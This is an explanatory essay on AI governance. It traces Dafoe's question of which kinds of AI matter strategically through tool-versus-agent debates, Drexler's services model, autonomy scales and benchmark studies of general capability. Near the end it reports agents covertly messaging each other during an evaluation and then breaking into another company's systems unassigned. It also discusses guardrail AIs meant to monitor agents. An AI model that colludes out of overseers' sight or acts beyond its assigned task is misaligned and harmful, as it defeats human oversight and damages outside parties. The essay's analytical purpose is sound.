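# What kinds of advanced AI there could be, and which of their capabilities and properties matter strategically

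## The question in Dafoe's 2018 agenda

AI governance is the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced artificial intelligence. The field covers laws, treaties, company policies and military doctrine, and almost every proposal depends on assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. For example, a treaty written for a handful of giant systems in guarded buildings would be of little use if there were millions of small ones.

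Allan Dafoe made an early attempt to turn those pictures into a research question in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, dated August 2018. (Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.) The agenda divides the field into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. Dafoe compares the whole task to building a city, where somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, somebody has to deal with developers and residents who want different things, and somebody has to draw the master plan. The question of what kinds of AI there could be falls in the first cluster, in section 1.2, "Kinds, Capabilities, and Properties of AI", under the heading "Mapping Technical Possibilities".

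### Why the speed of progress comes first

The value of section 1.2 depends largely on capabilities arriving at different times, as Dafoe explains in section 1.1. Some people expect AI to improve suddenly, at some point, across a broad range of tasks. If they are right, most of the important capabilities "would come online at the same explosive moment", and much of the work on kinds and sequences would be wasted. Knowing the order is useful when there is time to act between arrivals. For example, if superhuman lie detection came five years before superhuman hacking, governments could learn from the first and prepare for the second, but they would have little time to do so if both came in the same month.

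Dafoe lists several ways in which progress could be sudden and broad. Many tasks might depend on one common ability, much as deep learning made progress possible in image recognition, translation, speech and game playing. A single bottleneck, such as the lack of a large training dataset, might disappear. There might be an "overhang", meaning a stock of computing power, data or insight that goes unused until some missing piece arrives. Or AI might become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its successors. Dafoe names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom among those who argue for rapid general progress, and Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace among the sceptics. He leaves the question open but grants the sceptics that technology has mostly advanced gradually and unevenly.

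The condition matters more for sequences than for properties. If everything arrived at once, people would still have to live with systems that favoured attackers or concentrated power, but they would have had no time to study them.

### What section 1.2 asks

Dafoe opens by urging researchers to "systematically think through the kinds of AI that could be developed", but he does not provide a taxonomy. The text does not divide AI into agents, tools and services. That division comes from other writers, including Eric Drexler, who models AI as a collection of services. Dafoe's references on kinds of AI are in a footnote and concern kinds of mind: two pieces by Murray Shanahan on what minds might exist besides human ones, and José Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds*.

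The agenda sets a threshold instead of offering a taxonomy. Dafoe defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He deliberately places this bar between two other uses of the term. Holden Karnofsky had reserved it for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while looser use covers any reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe admits that a lower bar than Karnofsky's may dilute attention, but he accepts this because the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them.

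Dafoe then lists areas where AI could cross the threshold by being superhuman or otherwise transformative: cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, surveillance, profiling, lie detection, persuasion, finance, strategy, engineering, manufacturing and other parts of science and technology. These appear to be examples, and he does not rank them.

Dafoe adds that AI could transform industries and the world order without any superhuman ability, through the accumulation of small changes in the cost or performance of things machines already do. Someone watching only for superhuman abilities would miss these changes. A footnote quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who feared in 2017 that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century, based on trends that began before self-driving vehicles had replaced any drivers. Dafoe thinks AI could displace enough workers to cause a political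 and economic crisis the size of the Great Depression, even if no single capability is especially new.

### Narrow AI, general AI and foundation models

Dafoe uses "narrow" in two ways. In the sense that matters for strategy, narrow AI is transformative in one area and arrives "unbundled" from other transformative capabilities. But Dafoe also calls a trained system narrow when it solves one problem well and cannot generalise as broadly as a person. In 2018 the two went together. Programs were vastly superhuman at some games and hopeless at others, and systems that could translate or recognise faces failed on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models now solve such puzzles easily.

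Dafoe defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reason broadly across domains. He distinguishes this from human-level ability. An AGI could in principle reason less well than an adult, and a collection of systems without general reasoning could be superhuman at many things. Still, Dafoe finds it plausible that the two would coincide in practice. He reports that many thinkers suspect there is some core faculty of general intelligence. They think a machine with even a four-year-old's level of this faculty could learn new domains quickly, because it could also use superhuman memory, speed and a library of specialised programs. The strategic importance of AGI then depends on whether its abilities arrive together, what they lead to and how early they arrive.

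The kind of system that came to dominate AI after 2018 doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, named it the foundation model. This is a model trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision at scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercise comes from the data itself, for instance guessing a missing word in a sentence, so nobody has to pay for labels. Developers then adapt the model with further training or describe the task to it in words. The Stanford group rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting.

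A foundation model can be narrow in one of Dafoe's two senses without being narrow in the other. It can generalise across many tasks and still reach a transformative level in, say, hacking well before it does so in persuasion. A large variety of products can also rest on very few underlying systems. Bommasani and colleagues found that by 2021 almost all the best language-processing models were adaptations of a handful of foundation models, and that any flaw in one of those passed to everything built on it. Counting kinds of AI by application would therefore give a very different answer from counting the underlying systems.

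The definition is imprecise in borderline cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, distinguishes foundation models from narrow ones by the breadth of their training data and their range of uses. It treats weather data as too narrow to qualify, and says a model that only generates music has a much smaller range of uses than a language model. It concedes that both tests may be too vague for law, and suggests that a regulator could list specific architectures or behaviours instead. The question Dafoe posed for researchers now also helps to decide whom a statute covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that "general-purpose AI" is now a basic category in the European Union's AI Act, and that "frontier AI" was the central term at the British government's safety summit in 2023.

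The vocabulary has not settled either. A literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, lists AGI, superintelligence, foundation models, comprehensive AI services and half a dozen other terms under a heading for "forms of advanced AI". These terms describe different things. "Superintelligence" is about how capable a system is, "foundation model" about how its makers trained it, and "comprehensive AI services" about how work is divided among systems, so the same future could contain all of them.

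### Strategic properties and the limits of foresight

Dafoe then moves from kinds and capabilities to strategic properties. These are the features of a technology that change how actors compete, cooperate or hold power, such as whether it favours attack or defence. He asks about perceived properties as well as real ones, because states act on what they believe a rival's technology can do.

Dafoe ends the section by asking whether people will be able to foresee the character, timing and order of developments, and whether AI will be so dual-use that outsiders cannot tell a dangerous military project from a harmless commercial one. Elsewhere in the agenda, he gives reasons for modesty about such predictions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Penicillin took about ten years to get from Fleming's discovery to a convincing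 demonstration and a major funder.

The record of predicting AI since 2018 is mixed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could take on a new task from a written description alone. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained it specifically to do so or expected that it would. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". His predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

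Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and he is famous partly because the technical half of his forecast came out well. But if other forecasts follow the same pattern, that is a problem for section 1.2. Strategic properties depend on how people and states use a technology, so they fall largely in the half he got wrong.

### From kinds of AI to perspectives on it

Dafoe still listed "Kinds, capabilities, and properties?" as an open question in slides he presented in 2019 (Future of Life Institute, 2019). In a second essay titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) takes a different approach. He describes three perspectives that people bring to the subject and argues that each leads them to worry about different risks and work on different institutions.

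In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few AI agents have cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The main danger is loss of human control, which becomes more likely if developers race each other and cut corners on safety. The institutions that matter are therefore the few laboratories likely to build such a system. Dafoe adds the problem of who controls a superintelligence once it exists and who shares in what it produces, which he calls constitution design. He thinks the scenario this perspective describes is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary for one. Its best-known current advocate is probably Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the group's scenario *AI 2027* had AI agents beating humans at virtually every task within two years, leading to an arms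 race between the United States and China.

On the AI ecology perspective, advanced AI is a diverse population of systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, which together exceed what humans can do. No single system dominates. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), develops this view in the most detail and calls its hypothesis "patchwork AGI". In its example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A coordinating agent has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the revenue figures and a third run the trend analysis, and then writes the summary.

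They argue that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and connect them. They also point to the weakness of single systems, citing software tasks of under three hours as the limit for most models. By late 2026, however, the strongest models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress doesn't affect the argument about cost. If the hypothesis is right, tests of individual models could miss the arrival of AGI, and keeping it safe would mean running an economy of agents, with walled-off markets, reputations and audits. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) also favours groups of diverse agents, arguing that a single system risks monoculture and stagnation. This is a reason to build AI this way, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will.

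In the remaining perspective, AI is a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even mundane AI could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance cheap or undermine nuclear deterrence. Dafoe calls such dangers structural. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented them with better judgment. Existing institutions and the social scientists who understand them matter much more on this view.

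Narayanan and Kapoor are its most prominent current defenders, through their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They claim that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost. They argue that an AI that improved its own design would not remove any of these obstacles. A year after the essay appeared, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still took "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question.

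Dafoe holds that the perspectives are compatible, since somebody who fears superintelligence above all still needs to understand the economy and the rivalries into which it would emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that their view can be combined with that of *AI 2027*, and warn of an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two positions answer different questions. Dafoe is deciding how a research community should divide its effort under uncertainty, which can include work on scenarios that cannot all come true. Narayanan and Kapoor are making a causal claim, that obstacles outside an AI system will hold however capable the system becomes. Nobody can consistently believe both their view and that of *AI 2027* about the same decade, though a funder can support work on both.

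### The three lenses of 2022

Dafoe's 2022 chapter *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, avoids the clash by changing what its categories describe. It proposes three lenses: AI as a general purpose technology, as an information technology and as an intelligence technology. All three apply at once and describe what AI already is, whereas the 2020 perspectives were partly guesses about what it would become. Each later lens is roughly a special case of the one before, and each has its own set of historical cases.

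General purpose technologies raise growth, but they also disrupt livelihoods and provoke resistance from people who expect to lose out. Their civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. Information technologies are expensive to create but cheap to copy, which tends to concentrate markets. They also shift power towards whoever can monitor others. The telegraph and radio took away much of the independence of ambassadors and ship captains, and autonomous weapons could let commanders bypass officers who might refuse to fire on civilians.

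The intelligence lens covers anything that improves the ability to solve cognitive tasks. Within it, Dafoe adds a spectrum from tools to agents that his 2018 agenda lacked. At one end are tools such as an abacus or a dictionary, which do one thing and need a user. At the other are systems, such as a market's price mechanism or a bureaucracy, and agents, which behave more like coherent goal-seekers, such as a corporation, a military general staff or a monarch's chief adviser. Most of the examples are human institutions, to show that people have long delegated thinking to entities they could not fully control. Dafoe cites Enron's managers and the American Joint Chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis as failures of alignment. He adds that with AI, the people nominally in charge may not even know what questions to ask. He considers the intelligence lens the least developed of the lenses in the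 literature and probably the one that shows the most important effects.

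## Agents, tools or services

The dispute over whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent predates the spectrum in Dafoe's 2022 chapter by ten years. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research group that wanted to work out how to make a superintelligent agent safe, or "Friendly". Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the group as a charity. One of his objections was that the group assumed any AGI would be an agent (reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

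### Karnofsky's two steps

On Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable results and which other actions score well.

His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or stay at home. Some programs can work as either tools or agents. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each instead.

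Karnofsky thought a tool would be much safer because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Almost all software already worked as a tool, so he thought people should picture AGI that way by default.

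Karnofsky anticipated several objections. He argued that if a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and leave the decision to people. If rival teams built agents to gain power quickly, they would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too, so he thought the remedy would be security measures. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, relabelled the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". This put it back among the question-answering machines that Karnofsky had tried to distinguish it from.

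The display step is probably the weakest part of the proposal. A map shows a driver nearly everything that matters about a route, but a summary of a plan to reorganise a hospital system has to leave out most of the plan. Whatever writes the summary therefore determines what people see.

### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will earn more by letting AI act, and that AI which acts will also become more intelligent. (Gwern dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013, but it appeared on 11 May 2012, and Karnofsky added an update that September.)

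The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose human review takes a share h of the time and AI does everything else s times as fast as before. The whole process then runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast, and this speedup can never exceed 1/h. If a job takes an hour and half of that is review, an AI that works ten times as fast cuts the job to 33 minutes. An infinitely fast AI would cut it to 30 minutes, a twofold speedup. If review takes a tenth of the hour, the maximum speedup is tenfold.

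The pressure to remove the human reviewer grows as the AI improves. In the 33-minute version, review takes 30 minutes, so there is little else left to cut. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that halves its speed by keeping human review loses to its rivals. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as teams, and from about 2007 wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

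Amdahl's law only covers speed, though. Where a mistake is much worse than a delay, a company has good reason to keep the reviewer. It can also check a few risky steps and let the rest run without review, as several developers now do.

Gwern argues that a system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known versions of this. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern even counts attention, the mechanism by which a neural network focuses on the relevant parts of its input, as a kind of action.

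Most of the choices on Gwern's list, however, happen inside the computer. A program can pick its own training examples and still do nothing in the world except display an answer, and Karnofsky's definition of a tool allows that. He even allowed a tool a fixed set of safe actions for gathering data. The real conflict is over experiments, because a system that may browse, run code and conduct trials will learn things that a system with a fixed data set cannot, and those permissions make it an agent.

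Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it has all of a tool's options, and having more options never makes the best one worse. This is correct about the best possible agent, but an agent that somebody actually trains may still do worse than a tool, because it has to learn when acting is useless. Gwern concedes that this takes enough data and a horizon long enough to make the exploration worthwhile. The proof also compares agents and tools only on the score that the developers chose. If that score leaves out something people care about, an agent can score higher than a tool while doing far more damage.

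The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build useful agents, but he expects large static models to supply most of the intelligence, with agents as light additions. He argues that training on static data to predict what comes next is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into the next-word predictor, and the rest into making it a usable chatbot. That model dates from 2022, and the share may well have fallen since, as developers have added more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

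If Barak is right, a powerful tool is feasible, but it may not stay a tool for long. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. To turn such a model into an agent, a developer mainly needs a program that runs the commands the model writes. Karnofsky's two steps can be separated here, since the same command can be shown on a screen or sent straight to a computer, but this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

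### Drexler's services

Karnofsky and Gwern both picture a single system and ask how much it should do. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the tasks to be done. Companies already sell translation, image recognition and search as separate services, and he expects the range to widen until it covers practically every task, including developing new services. Under this model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, the whole collection would have general intelligence without any single service needing to have it.

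Translation is his main example of a service that is highly capable but limited. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would still turn one text into another and then stop. Optimising it for quality and cost would concentrate its computation on that task.

Drexler's model also allows rapid self-improvement, which many people had assumed would require an agent that rewrites its own code. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate all of AI research, since the parts not yet automated are human tasks. One system might search for better network designs while others test them, and the improvement would occur across the industry rather than within a single agent. The products could stay fixed while in use, so developers could test them before release.

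Agents are one class of product in this model, and a customer can order one for a task that takes several days. Drexler sees little reason to build an agent that keeps transforming itself, because the development services could already supply anything useful it might invent. On Amdahl's law, he argues that people can guide and monitor basic research from outside its fast inner loop, and keep close oversight for applications, where customers want it anyway.

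He didn't present the model as safe. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent or serve people with bad intentions. The report is also partly a recommendation, which makes it harder to test as a forecast.

### One model for many tasks

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. When Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023, he thought the abstract model still fitted quite well. But he conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them. He still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than a set of task-focused ones.

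Matthew Barnett made the criticism sharper in the same year. He took the services model to suggest that companies would train a new system for each task, which is very wasteful once training is expensive. In his made-up example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to a task costs $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion by the old method and about $1 trillion by the new one. Specialised models would still exist, because small ones are cheaper to run, but most would descend from a few general ones. The few companies able to pay for those would control much of the market. (The example also implies that many capabilities could arrive close together, which the next section takes up.)

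By January 2026 Drexler was claiming that events had confirmed his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that systems made up of many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on particular tasks rather than pursue goals autonomously. He compares these workflows to the way institutions carry out large projects, where competing teams propose plans, decision-makers choose among them, other units carry out bounded tasks and monitors report problems.

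Drexler makes a good case about how people assemble AI systems, but the components are much more general than his 2019 report led readers to expect, and Barnett was right about who supplies them. Whether a workflow only organises tasks or pursues a goal also depends on how much it is allowed to do before a person reviews it.

### What developers have built

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5, instead of classifying them as either tools or agents.

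| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the user dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the user directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the user stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
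| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the user decides critical points | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many difficult subgoals | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The fourth scale, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system that only observes scores 0. A system with a small effect scores 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it works through people, and 3 if it acts on the physical world. An intermediate effect adds one point to these scores, and near-total control adds two.

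| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code in 2026 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 4 | 3–4 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the middle three systems. The scores for Google Maps and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are rough applications of their definitions. Claude Code gets 3 for autonomy when it asks before editing files or running commands, and 4 when a user lets it run unattended. Its efficacy is harder to score because the scale has no category for a program that changes live computer systems without a human intermediary. Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general, so greater autonomy doesn't require greater generality.

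*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of the agents companies sell. It describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser and 13 automate business processes. The index uses a different scale of autonomy, based on the user's role, which runs from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants are mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business agents often run at L3 to L5 once a company has set them up, and an incoming email may be enough to start one.

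The range within single products is more informative. ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Several browser agents stop only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Developers have turned Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents into a setting that varies from step to step. The survey can't show that agents are displacing tools, because it included only agents.

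Almost all of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, as one would expect from Barnett's argument. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents about the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four of the 30. Testing the model alone can miss dangers that come from the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

### Many agents together

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's model as a precedent for patchwork AGI. They think shared communication standards may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. A better coordinating program could therefore make a network suddenly more capable without changing its members. They suggest that one sign of patchwork AGI's arrival would be networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across many domains.

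The index suggests that connections between agents were still limited at the end of 2025. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools and data, but only six, all business products, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other.

Agents can also find their own ways to communicate. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Many of them then joined in breaking into another company's systems, though nobody had assigned them to do so.

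This counts against relying on bounded tasks alone to keep agents in bounds. Drexler's own defence against collusion also requires components with opposed roles, such as competitors, critics and monitors, and limits on how they communicate. The incident shows how much that defence depends on enforcing those limits.

### Building AI that does not act

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, treats the summer's incidents as part of a longer history of AI behaving in ways nobody intended. He and his colleagues had already proposed an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that would be non-agentic by design. It would help researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail against agents that other people build anyway.

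The guardrail partly addresses Gwern's economic argument. A fast automatic check wouldn't slow an agent down as a human reviewer does, so companies would have less reason to remove it. But the check has to be able to stop the agent without waiting for a person, which removes the human decision that made Karnofsky's tools seem safe. Safety then depends on whether the guardrail's judgments are honest and accurate, even when the agents it judges may be more capable than it is.

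Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 LawZero presented a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would watch other models, judge what they do and block them where necessary. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the system was still being built that November.

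## Whether capabilities arrive together or one by one

If most AI products rest on a few general models, as Barnett argued, one better model could improve many of them at once. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe argues that the concept of AGI is more useful strategically if AGI's capabilities arrive together, probably because they all follow from general reasoning. The concept is also more useful if AGI has transformative effects, such as setting off rapid and broad progress, and if it arrives early among the transformative capabilities.

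In a footnote, Dafoe gives counterexamples to the claims that capabilities will arrive together and that AGI will arrive early. There might be different kinds of general reasoning, with AI becoming vastly superhuman at some while remaining subhuman at others. AGI might also be much harder to build than AI that excels at surveillance, hacking or even inventing, for example in circuit design. Dafoe considers the transformative effects plausible and gives no counterexample to them.

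### How one missing input can hold back the rest

Dafoe uses a simple function to show how capabilities could improve suddenly. Let progress be f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z), the smallest of three inputs, such as computing power, data and algorithms. If X = 0 and Y = Z = 1, progress is 0, and increasing Y or Z has no effect. Once X rises to 1, progress rises to 1 too. If X were the last missing input for many capabilities, they would all arrive at about the same time.

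If inputs X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, raising X doesn't change the output until Y rises too, and people watching only the output would miss the progress in X. In practice, inputs can partly replace each other, as when extra computing power makes up for scarce data, so real jumps in output should usually be smaller than the function implies.

OpenAI saw something similar in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI then let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. On one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.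 The model itself was the same, so it already had much of the ability but needed better memory to use it.

### Whether one general ability explains the scores

Researchers have tested for bundling by asking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. They usually start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, would capture about a fifth of the variation if there were five unrelated benchmarks, and all of it if the five rose and fell together.

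Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, and the next two gave more weight to reasoning and programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks and the results of weaker models, which suggests that agent skills improve along with the other capabilities.

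Later studies mostly agree that the first component is large. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the first component or factor |
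|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, the first component of human test batteries typically holds 40 to 60% of the variation. But AI models are not a random sample, because developers mean each release to be better than the last, and an old model will score lower than a new one on almost any test. Zhu found that the general factor closely tracked release date. Adjusting for the date lowered the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough to include no drop at all. Krakauer's similar adjustment lowered the first component's share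 from 90% to 77%. A general factor remains in both cases, but it is weaker than in the raw figures.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% once models trained to reason at length arrived in September 2024. The later group has only four models, far too few to establish a decline. He also finds that most benchmarks are negatively correlated after he removes the general factor, with an average correlation of −0.24. But the method would produce a similar figure anyway. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

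Zhu ran a better test of whether one number is enough. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of tools, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Under a different family of statistical methods, using three factors made the predictions worse. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and any further structure is hard to identify.

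None of this shows why the scores move together. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known focus on coding. In a contingent world, the order in which capabilities arrive would depend heavily on what developers pay for, so their spending on training data might predict that order better than a general capability score.

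The studies also measure how strongly skills are correlated across models, which is slightly different from Dafoe's question of whether capabilities arrive together. Capabilities can improve together and still become useful years apart. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower at controlling robots than at mathematics, the two skills would be perfectly correlated, but a model that scored 90 in mathematics would score only 40 at controlling robots.

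### How uneven the models of 2026 are

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it got 92%.

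The method for these calculations is already known. One contributor, for example, had worked out a result about black holes in five dimensions and asked for the same result in four. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to construct theories, ask good questions of them and turn those questions into calculations. AI agents had by then solved several important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, but had not made a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. This may be because famous open problems in mathematics are already stated as precise questions.

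Models do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, the newer models scored near chance or below it. The rerun suggests that models' progress in mathematics had not carried over to judging research. It doesn't show that they got worse at it, because with 92 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by five points.

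Language models are also weak at controlling a body. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Anthropic found that success depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller already trained to move the robot.

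Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since a benchmark's designers decide how hard it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but these scores don't show that it is better at mathematics than at using a computer. Comparisons with people are more informative. Most adults can pick up a box and very few can do advanced physics, but AI hasn't acquired these skills in that order, so how hard people find a skill is a poor guide to when AI will acquire it.

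### How quickly a gap can close

When it appeared, the ARC-AGI-3 set of games seemed to show a large and lasting gap between people and AI. Players have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

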